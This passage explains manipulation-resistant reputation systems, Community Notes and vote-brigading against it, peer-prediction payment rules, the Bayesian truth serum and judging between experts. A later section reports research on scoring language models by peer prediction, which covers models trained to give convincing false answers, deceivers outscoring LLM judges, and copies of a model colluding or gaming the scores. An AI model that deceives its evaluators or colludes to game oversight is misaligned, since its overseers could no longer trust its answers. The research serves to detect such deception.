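Steinhardt and colleagues prove a more general version in which reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the owner, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order as the owner. This assumption is reasonable for a site with a single standard, but less so for films, where honest people disagree.

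### When feedback comes after the decision

Someone who watches a film on a stranger's advice finds out afterwards whether the advice was good. Online learning algorithms, which update after every decision, can use this feedback instead of an owner's ratings.

Resnick and Sami designed the Influence Limiter for recommender systems, such as those that suggest films. Ratings arrive one after another, and each one moves the system's prediction of how much the user will like the film. If the user later rates the film, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards the user's own rating or away from it. Raters who reduced the error gain influence, and those who increased it lose influence. The total damage a rater does can never exceed the total good they do by more than *c*/*n*, a small starting allowance.

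An attacker with up to *n* accounts can therefore do at most *c* of total net damage across all items. This limit holds however few of the raters are honest. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001 and can increase it only by improving predictions. Raters who want to maximize their influence also do best by rating honestly.

This protection means discarding part of what honest newcomers contribute, because the system can't yet distinguish them from attackers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*), and that no equally robust system can do fundamentally better. Raising *n* from a thousand to a million accounts roughly doubles this loss when *c* = 1. If attackers can open unlimited accounts, a robust system has to discard everything honest raters contribute.

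The limit applies to net damage, so a film studio could rate other films honestly and then use the influence it gained to inflate its own film's rating. The limit also covers only a rating's immediate effect. An attacker who can predict how the system will respond may submit a rating that causes harm later by distorting how the system uses other people's ratings.

The Influence Limiter protects one user, or a group of users who all get the same recommendations. Paul Christiano's *Manipulation-resistant online learning* studies ways for many users with different tastes to share their experiences safely. It calls an algorithm manipulation-resistant if honest users do nearly as well as they would have by pooling their data and following the best fixed strategy for their group. The algorithm isn't told which users are honest.

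Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, gives a precise version. There are *N* users and *M* experts, and in each of *T* rounds one user picks an expert to follow. That user then learns how well every expert would have done, including those the user didn't follow, and posts the results for others to see. Dishonest users can post anything. For every set *H* of honest users,

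$$\text{loss of } H \;\le\; \text{loss of the best single expert for } H \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{T(\log M + N)}\right),$$

where *O* hides a constant factor.

The algorithm learns separately for each user whether each expert's advice helps that user. A manipulator can raise a bad expert's general standing by reporting excellent results. But when honest users then follow that expert and report losses, the algorithm stops offering them the expert's advice.

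For users who make *k* decisions each, working alone costs each of them an extra loss of the order of √(*k* log *M*) while they find out which expert is best. If a share *α* of the users are honest, and this is less than half, sharing reduces the figure to about

$$\sqrt{k\left(\frac{\log M}{|H|} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)},$$

where |*H*| is the number of honest users. The first term is the cost of finding the best expert, which the group now shares. The second is the cost of finding out which of about 1/*α* possible groups to trust. With a million experts and a large crowd of whom a tenth are honest, sharing reduces the extra loss by about 60%, leaving constants aside, even though nine users in ten may be lying.

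*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a guarantee that requires less feedback than seeing how every expert would have done. Users decide whether to deal with one another, or with something like a film or a restaurant, and learn only their own payoff from dealings that go ahead. Honest users together receive at least what they would have received by always dealing with each other and never with anyone else, minus a loss of the order of *ρ*(*NT*²)^(1/3), where *ρ* is the largest possible payoff. This holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

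Over *k* interactions per user, each dishonest user adds at most about *ρk*^(2/3) to this loss, where *ρ* is the largest payoff. Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee less than about *ρk*^(1/2), because honest users have to lose something before they can recognize a dishonest one. For 1,000 interactions per user, these bounds are about 100 and 32 times the largest payoff.

The loss per dishonest interaction therefore shrinks over time, but slowly. If a tenth of the users are honest and people meet at random, the possible loss drops below the honest users' best possible gain only after roughly a million interactions each, again ignoring constants. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a later system that approaches the best behaviour after a number of interactions per user that doesn't grow with the size of the community.

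The 2014 protocol assumes verifiable identities, and its guarantee weakens with every fake account. Christiano's dissertation gives tighter limits when the system has access to a social network with few links between honest users and manipulators. The network helps because persuading a thousand honest people to befriend fake accounts is much harder than opening a thousand accounts. The 2014 protocol also doesn't ensure that each honest user gains by following it, an incentive problem covered in the next section.

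All these results assume that honest users find out how their decisions turned out, so they don't help the car owner who can't tell whether the mechanic replaced the part.

### Community Notes

X (formerly Twitter) uses one of these ideas on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes adding context to potentially misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. According to X's *Introduction* to the system, a note needs agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings, rather than a majority vote.

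The platform's team set out this kind of "bridging" algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original name. *Community Notes by X* explains the rating model. "Not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. The algorithm then looks for numbers that best reproduce the ratings by the formula

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here *μ* is a baseline, *i*_u measures how generous rater *u* is, *f*_u is the rater's viewpoint, *f*_n is the note's appeal to that viewpoint, and *i*_n is the note's score. The algorithm receives no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the division that best explains who agrees with whom, which turns out to be largely political. As in a covariance table with a cartel, the ratings contain two patterns, and the algorithm is meant to remove the political one before it scores the note.

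Suppose right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, left-leaning raters have −1, and raters don't differ in generosity. Every right-leaning rater finds note A helpful and every left-leaning rater finds it unhelpful, so if 80 of its 100 raters lean right, it has 80% approval. Note B has 70% approval on both sides. The formula fits A's ratings with 0.5 + 0.5*f*_u and B's with 0.7. A note's score is the constant term, so B scores higher even though A has a higher approval rate. The real algorithm also penalizes large note scores more than large viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to politics where it can.

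X has added other defences. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, X gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful, partly to make manipulation harder. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a higher threshold for notes that more raters mark as incorrect than expected, given who those raters are. Meta has adopted notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta's *Community Notes* presents them as a replacement for third-party fact-checkers.

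The evidence on accuracy is favourable but comes mostly from X itself. The company reports that professional reviewers in its pilot test rated most notes highly on accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. The test covered notes that would have appeared on posts, so it can't show how many accurate notes the algorithm held back.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) analysed 1.8 million Community Notes on X and found that only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The unpublished notes include some arguing that a post needs no note, a label that about 68% of the posts in the study had attracted, so the low rate doesn't show how many good notes the algorithm blocked. The top 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that notes appeared slowly, and reports that X announced a trial of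 a new scoring method in November 2025 in response to such criticism.

Requiring approval from both sides makes it harder to promote a bad note but can make it easier to block a good one. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters judge a note, and 70% of each side approve. Ten attackers whose earlier ratings place them on the right then rate it "not helpful". Overall approval falls only to 64%, but approval on the right falls to 47%, because the attackers are 9% of all raters but a third of the smaller side. The note's score in the simplified model falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

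*Community notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation* (2025) tested the actual Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings. Bad raters making up 5–20% of the total could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also held back a substantial share of helpful notes when raters were merely polarized. How well these results apply to the real system depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones, but people do attempt such attacks.

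In *As tech companies further embrace community notes* (Columbia Journalism Review), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes an attempt to vote down a community note. A conspiracy-theory account called Shadow of Ezra had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it won "helpful" status within about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged followers to vote on notes.

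X now lets AI systems write notes as well. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which evaluates their first seven months, explains that a note appears publicly only if raters on both sides approve of it. AI writers can therefore provide more notes sooner, but they can't produce the agreement needed to publish them. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, complained that X had introduced AI contributors without addressing the system's slowness, its poor coverage of the most harmful posts or its dependence on professional fact-checkers.

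Agreement across a political divide is better evidence than the same amount of agreement within one side, because it is unlikely to come from partisan bias. But it measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, so a true note can fail if one side doesn't want to hear it. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a 2026 rumour that one update of the vote count contained no ballots for the candidate Spencer Pratt. County records disproved it, and so did a federal prosecutor aligned with Pratt's political side, yet Community Notes struggled with the claim. The test can also pass a false note if both sides share a misconception, because the model removes only the disagreements between them.

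## Can sources be paid to be honest when nobody can check them?

Many sources give poor reports because good reports take effort or because the truth is awkward to tell. Paying for correct answers would help, but the payer would need to know them. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that instead score each source by how its reports relate statistically to other sources' reports. These rules can make honesty the best choice for a source that expects the others to be honest. It is much harder to prevent all the sources from settling on a useless answer.

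### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two raters whenever their reports match. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) use a small example, adapted here to restaurants, to explain why this rule fails. Half the restaurants in a town are good and half are mediocre. A good restaurant serves 85% of its diners a good meal and a mediocre one serves 45%, so 65% of all meals are good.

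A diner who has just had a bad meal should think there is a 79% chance that the restaurant is mediocre. But even mediocre restaurants serve many good meals, so the next diner still has a 54% chance of getting one. If the platform pays diners for agreeing with each other, the disappointed diner does better by saying the meal was good. This rule rewards diners for guessing what others will say and discourages the unusual reports that readers would most like to see.

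### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution is to turn each report into a prediction of another rater's report. If the first diner reports a good meal, the platform calculates a 71% chance that the second diner will report one too. If the first diner reports a bad meal, the figure is 54%. The first diner's score is the logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the second diner's actual report:

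| First diner's report | Second diner reports a good meal | Second diner reports a bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| Good meal | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad meal | −0.62 | −0.77 |

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. After a bad meal, the diner believes that the second diner has a 54% chance of a good one. The expected scores are therefore

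$$\text{honest: } 0.54(-0.62) + 0.46(-0.77) \approx -0.69,$$

$$\text{dishonest: } 0.54(-0.34) + 0.46(-1.24) \approx -0.75.$$

An honest report also scores higher than a dishonest one after a good meal, at −0.60 compared with −0.66. The scores are all negative, but the platform can add a constant to every payment without changing anybody's incentives.

This calculation assumes that the second diner is honest. If each diner expects the other to be honest, neither can gain by lying, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. The platform also has to know the probabilities, perhaps from past ratings, and the diners have to agree with them. Miller and colleagues point out that a reviewer with extra knowledge may have a reason to lie. For example, an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think may slant a report towards their view.

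The incentive can also be small. Suppose forming an honest opinion takes a diner one dollar's worth of effort. Honest diners score −0.63 on average, while a diner who says "good" without thinking can expect −0.66, a difference of only 0.024 before rounding. The platform would have to multiply every score by more than 41 to make the effort worthwhile, and the best and worst payments would then be about $37 apart.

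### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose all the diners say "good" whatever they ate. Each of them scores −0.34 every time, and anyone who switched to "bad" would score −0.62. So this is also an equilibrium, and the diners score higher than in the honest one, with no effort. Everyone saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, although each diner then scores only −0.77.

These are uninformative equilibria, in which the reports contain no information about the items. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why peer prediction always has them. If the other raters' reports don't depend on what those raters saw, a rater's own observation can't help predict the reports, so using it earns no reward.

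Miller and colleagues suggest charging each rater's payment to another rater. The payments then add up to zero, so the raters can't all earn more by colluding. But honest raters also average zero, and lazy ones still save effort. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Using several items at once

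A rater who always says "good" agrees with other raters about different restaurants as often as about the same one. Multi-task peer prediction uses this to detect empty agreement. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) credits the first such scheme to Dasgupta and Ghosh. In its simplest form, a pair of raters earns

$$\Pr(\text{agree on the same item}) - \Pr(\text{agree on different items}).$$

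Two honest diners agree about the same restaurant 62.5% of the time. Their reports on two unrelated restaurants match 54.5% of the time, because good meals are common. Their score is the difference, 0.08. If both always say "good", the score is 100% − 100% = 0, and if both toss coins it is 50% − 50% = 0. The score is half the covariance that Parisi and colleagues use to estimate accuracy, so it also counts shared errors as evidence of quality.

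Other schemes pay for mutual information, which measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about another. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images when nobody knows the true diagnosis. Each hospital is paid according to an estimate of the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's. A hospital that garbles its labels, or replaces some with guesses, can lower the mutual information but not raise it. But reversing every label leaves it unchanged, so the payment doesn't discourage the flip described in the second section.

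With enough structure, a payment scheme can make honesty pay at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do. One such scheme tabulates how often two raters give each combination of answers and calculates the table's determinant, which is expected to be zero when one rater's answers give no information about the other's. It bases payment on the product of the determinants from two separate batches of items, so the expected payment is never negative. Four items are enough for yes/no questions. But if the other raters report nothing useful, honest and lazy raters both expect to earn zero.

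*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that asking raters about several items often gives stronger guarantees or needs fewer assumptions about what raters know. But raters must have no reason beforehand to expect different answers to different items. The standard proofs also assume that raters treat all items the same way and that each rater observes only one thing about each item.

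### The surprisingly popular answer

Some questions come alone, with no similar items to compare. For these, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks all respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer *k* then earns

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

where x̄ is the share of people who gave that answer and ȳ is the average share that people predicted (a geometric average). Respondents also earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

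People can expect a positive score for answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who likes a film has one more reason than everybody else to think it is popular. That person should therefore expect more people to like it than the crowd predicts, and so expect the honest answer to earn a positive score.

The organiser doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance, unlike in Miller and colleagues' scheme. But Gao and colleagues note that the original guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents. Later versions work with small groups. In one, the organiser takes a second person's prediction, moves it up or down according to the first person's answer, and scores the result against a third person's answer.

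The same idea can pick out the correct answer when the majority is wrong. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, so they predict that 65% will say yes. People who aren't sure predict between 65% and 90%. The average prediction might be 75%, which is higher than the actual 65%.

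| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Truth serum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75% | 65% | −0.14 |
| No | 25% | 35% | +0.34 |

"No" is less popular than "yes" but more popular than people predicted, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual "yes" share would be 90%, the top of the range of predictions, and "yes" would be surprisingly popular instead. The method gives the right answer in both cases, as long as people understand how others would answer in each case and at least some are unsure which case they are in.

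In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Predictions of future events have proved harder. In three preregistered studies published in 2020, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining judgments when they applied it to the judgments of people who had shown expertise in a test.

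It can also fail on factual questions if people predict badly. If everyone in the Philadelphia example had no idea what others would say and predicted a 50–50 split, the wrong answer would be surprisingly popular. And if nobody has any evidence about the capital, asking for predictions won't provide it.

### Are a few spot checks better?

Gao and colleagues question the assumption that each rater observes only one thing about each item. A student grading another student's essay can read it carefully or just glance at its length. If everyone grades by length, the grades agree perfectly and still differ from essay to essay, as honest grades would, so comparing agreement across items doesn't expose the shortcut.

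Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on reports can always make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium, unless its designer knows the probabilities in advance. Such a rule pays for patterns in the reports, whatever produced them. For any such rule, there is therefore a situation in which an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the work being graded, produces a pattern that pays at least as well as the honest one. Since checking length takes no effort and reading does, every student then prefers to grade by length.

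Their alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a random share *p* of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant's grade on those essays and a fixed amount on the rest. Honest effort is the best choice for a student, whatever the others do, when

$$p\,\bigl(E[\text{reward if careful}] - E[\text{reward if lazy}]\bigr) > \text{cost of effort}.$$

Suppose that half the essays are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Careful students grade 80% of essays correctly, with effort they value at $1 per essay. The assistant is always right. The reward is $10 times the multi-task score above, so on a checked essay a careful student expects $10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = $3, and a student who goes by length expects $0. Checking a third of the essays is then enough to make careful grading worthwhile.

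In this example, using peer prediction on the unchecked essays instead of paying a fixed amount doubles the number of checks needed to make honest grading the better-paid equilibrium. Students who all go by length always agree with one another, so they earn $5 on each unchecked essay, while two careful students agree on 68% of essays and earn only $1.80. The checks have to make up for this difference too, so the assistant has to check 68% of the essays.

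Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding peer prediction never reduces the required share of checks below what spot checks need alone. This holds for all the schemes they examined that don't require advance knowledge of the probabilities. They also report that a grading system based on spot checks worked well in a large class over three years.

Peer prediction can still be useful despite this result. The result assumes that the designer doesn't care how much the rewards cost, which is more realistic for grades and points than for money. It also compares the schemes by whether honesty is the most rewarding equilibrium, so peer prediction looks better if students are likely to settle on honesty even when another equilibrium is more rewarding. Spot checks are also impossible when nobody can judge the answers, as in the car repair and chess examples from the first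 section.

Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another way to combine the two approaches, which is to place students in a tree. The teacher checks only the students at the top, and each student below is scored against someone in the layer above. If the top layer is honest, the next layer does best by being honest, and so on down. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that honesty is then the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

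### Workers who copy from an AI

Another approach is to measure the low-effort signal and remove its influence. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model. These workers can agree with one another more often than careful people do. Detectors of AI-written text don't help when the answer is a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic".

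In this method, the firm that hires the workers first gets its own answers from a language model. It then calculates the multi-task score separately for the comments the model calls toxic and for those it calls harmless. Within the first group, a worker who copied the model's answers says "toxic" every time, and so agrees with any other worker as often on different comments as on the same one, which gives a score of zero. Two careful workers will disagree with the model about some of the same comments, so their score is positive.

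A model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters, using five models, including GPT-4, on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. To guarantee protection against every kind of cheating, the firm's answers would have to account for all the correlation between the cheaters' answers. They didn't, even when both sets of answers came from the same model. Someone could therefore still cheat in an elaborate way, such as by working out an honest answer and then blending it with the AI's.

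A weaker condition is enough against workers who simply copy or guess on some items. After the firm accounts for its own AI answers, two people's answers must still have more in common than two AI answers do, or than a person's answer and an AI answer do. This condition generally held when the firm used the same model as the cheaters, so the firm has to guess which model its workers are using.

Since nobody knew which real workers had cheated, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real worker scored higher than a cheater (chance is 50%). On the comparisons of AI answers, their method achieved 85%, against 70% for the best alternatives. On the three labelling tasks, it was only one or two points ahead. The Dawid–Skene procedure was often better when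 none of the cheaters copied an AI, but it got worse as copying became more common.

These tests treat all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been. The method also makes sense only if the firm wants something from people that the model can't supply, such as their own preferences. If the model's answers were always correct, an accurate worker would score zero.

### Scoring language models by peer prediction

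Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models themselves. Their method gives the models three roles. A source and a target each answer a question, and a third model, called the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's answer}).$$

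So a source earns more when its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. The expert doesn't judge whether either answer is correct.

The reasoning is that people who understand a problem can often predict the mistakes others will make, but people who make those mistakes can't often predict the right answer. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Those who know this can guess that others will say three, while those who say three have little reason to expect anyone to say four.

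The researchers collected about 37,000 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the method. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an LLM judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

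Qiu and colleagues asked some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers, then checked whether the scores could be used to tell them apart. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Surprisingly, peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap grew, and it worked well even when the expert model doing the scoring was 100 times smaller than the models it scored.

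Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out a likely answer for itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two sources' scores.

The expert's size is not the only thing that matters. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions with an expert of 360 million parameters. This fell to 44%, worse than chance, with an expert of 3 billion parameters, but rose to 74% with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a few questions with known answers.

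Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is also different from telling right answers from wrong ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to score correct answers slightly lower than incorrect ones (a correlation of −0.16), while an LLM judge of that size achieved 0.24. With a half-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction reached 0.19. The relationship between score and accuracy is stronger but uneven when comparing averages for whole fields, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

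The scoring can also fail when deceivers make up a large part of the group. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results conflicted when three of the four were.

### Models that grade one another

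Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use the determinant scheme described above to reward the models that judge answers instead of the model that gives them. One model answers questions, and three others, called discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. After each round, the method shifts the probabilities of the discriminators' verdicts towards those that would have earned a higher reward, without retraining the underlying models. The majority verdict then guides the model that answers.

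All the models had about 7 billion parameters. After ten rounds, the discriminators' majority vote was right on 87.0% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they were 22.5% and 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

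Part of the gain comes from a weak starting point. Before the game, one discriminator was already right on 82.9% of ARC-Challenge questions and 62.7% of MMLU questions, far ahead of the other two. The final vote beat that model alone by about four points on ARC-Challenge and eight on MMLU. Much of what the method achieved was to raise the two weaker discriminators almost to the level of the strongest.

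The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that the discriminators err independently. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by running the models separately. But models run separately can still share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. Two of the three discriminators were built on Qwen models, as was the model whose answers they judged.

### Do the guarantees apply to models?

The theorems describe agents who know what they believe, understand how they will be paid and choose the report that pays best. A language model taking an ordinary test isn't trying to earn a peer prediction score. Qiu and colleagues accept that, from the theory alone, one would expect results only from models that are trained on the score or that reason about how to maximize it. Their method also worked on ordinary models, but that is an experimental finding about those models, and it could stop holding for a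 model that learns how the scores work.

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, which brings models closer to the theory. But the existence of an honest equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it, because an equilibrium is only a point where no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. Chen and colleagues prove that their discriminators converge on honesty, assuming that the models start close to honest behaviour and stay there. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so they didn't test several models that keep adapting to one another's rewards.

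Copies of one model are a particular difficulty because a training update changes every copy at once, whereas equilibrium theorems rule out gains only when one source changes its behaviour and the others don't. The copies can also coordinate without communicating, because they have the same habits. Qiu and colleagues' method scores whole answers of several hundred words, so a shared writing style could make one copy's answer useful for predicting another's, much as essay length does for lazy students. A larger and more varied group should help, but in their talk Qiu and colleagues call such remedies for collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

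Even a perfect guarantee would cover only honesty. If several models sincerely believe the same falsehood, peer prediction pays them to report it.

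## Do credentials, confidence and consistency show that a source is right?

The methods described so far compare sources over many items. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed can't use them, because the juror has just two sources and one item. The juror can judge only from what the engineers say and what can be learned about them.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice in this position could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence:

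- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including credentials such as degrees
- signs that an expert has an interest in one answer or is biased towards it
- the experts' track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise. A quick, confident manner is a much weaker sign, because experienced debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

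Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap may be because companies chose to study their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader with no other evidence has reason to trust the independent report more.

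Credentials are a form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners think the student has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts, so the degree is only as reliable as the examiners' judgement. If the whole field is mistaken, its degrees show that the holders have learned the same mistaken views.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, although checking them seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks. He answers that a question that is hard now can become easy later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably has expertise, especially if there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses. Experts with such a record can then vouch for others.

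Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using these criteria well takes expertise. Working brakes show that a mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old pads needed replacing. In the dispute over climate change, both sides can point to people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having financial motives. Novices then rely on credentials issued by institutions they already trust. Levy concludes that the criteria extend trust from one source to another without showing that the original trust was deserved.

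This objection is strongest for long-running public disputes because, as Levy points out, disputes tend not to last when the track records are easy to read. Levy accepts that a track record gives some guidance in everyday choices, such as choosing between two mechanics with different repair records.

### Do followers add evidence?

Counting the experts on each side is not always a reliable test of which side is right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same opinion from a thousand followers gives a novice no more reason to accept it than hearing it from the guru.

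The argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the 80% adviser from the running example says "yes". The odds that this is right are 4 to 1. If a second person then says "yes" too, the novice should multiply those odds by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{second says yes} \mid \text{first says yes, truth is yes})}{\Pr(\text{second says yes} \mid \text{first says yes, truth is no})}.$$

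For a follower who always repeats the adviser, both probabilities are 100%, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The fraction is also 1 for a follower who repeats the adviser only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the adviser is right or wrong. But if someone repeats 90% of the adviser's correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability of "yes" from 80% to 86%. So the second person's agreement supports the answer only if they are more likely to agree when the adviser is right, though they don't have to be fully independent.

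Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the argument with a weather example. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, so their trust is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable.

Suppose, for example, that half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time about whether it will rain, and the other half guess. A forecast from an unknown forecaster is then right 70% of the time. Now suppose a follower repeats the forecast without checking it, but chose the forecaster with some care, having an 80% chance of accepting a good forecaster and a 20% chance of accepting a guesser. The forecaster is now 80% likely to be a good one, and the forecast is 82% likely to be right.

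This is consistent with Goldman's formula, where the fraction comes to about 2 because the follower is more likely to repeat correct forecasts than wrong ones. The example refutes only the simpler idea that someone who repeats a source without checking its answers can never add anything. However many such followers there are, they can show only that the forecaster is a good one, so the forecast can't become more than 90% likely to be right. But if two forecasters who are both known to be good reach the same forecast independently, it is almost 99% likely to be right.

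Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that an additional opinion adds nothing when anyone who knew the first opinion could have predicted it with certainty. This can happen even if nobody copies anybody. In Barnett's example, one person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and says it is female, while millions of others judge from its strut and say it is male. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Anyone who knows one verdict based on the strut can therefore predict all the others based on it, so the millions count as a single opinion and the chicken is equally likely to be male or female.

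### When stories fit together

Reports can also seem credible because they fit together. In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) imagines three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One says that John was at the crime scene, another that John has a gun, and the third that John transferred a large sum to his bank account shortly afterwards. Together they make a fairly convincing case, although none would be convincing alone.

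Philosophers have proposed several formulas for measuring how coherent a set of reports is. Two impossibility results show that no informative measure based on the probabilities of the reported claims can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. The results hold even when the witnesses are all somewhat reliable, report independently and are equally reliable in the cases being compared.

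Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider *n* witnesses who each report a different claim. Before anyone reports, there is a probability *a*ᵢ that exactly *i* of the claims are false. If a witness is *x* times as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, the probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, is

$$\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i x^i}.$$

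Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as 1 − *x*. At a reliability of 0.9, witnesses are a tenth as likely to report a false claim as a true one, and at 0.5 they are half as likely. Here is what happens to two pairs of claims:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both true, before the reports | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly one true, before the reports | 70% | 10% |
| Neither true, before the reports | 10% | 80% |
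| Both true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 74% | 85% |
| Both true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 35% | 29% |

Pair B looks more coherent because its two claims are usually true or false together. It is more likely than pair A to be true when the witnesses are reliable, but less likely when they are unreliable. If pair A were considered more coherent instead, the more coherent pair would be less likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable.

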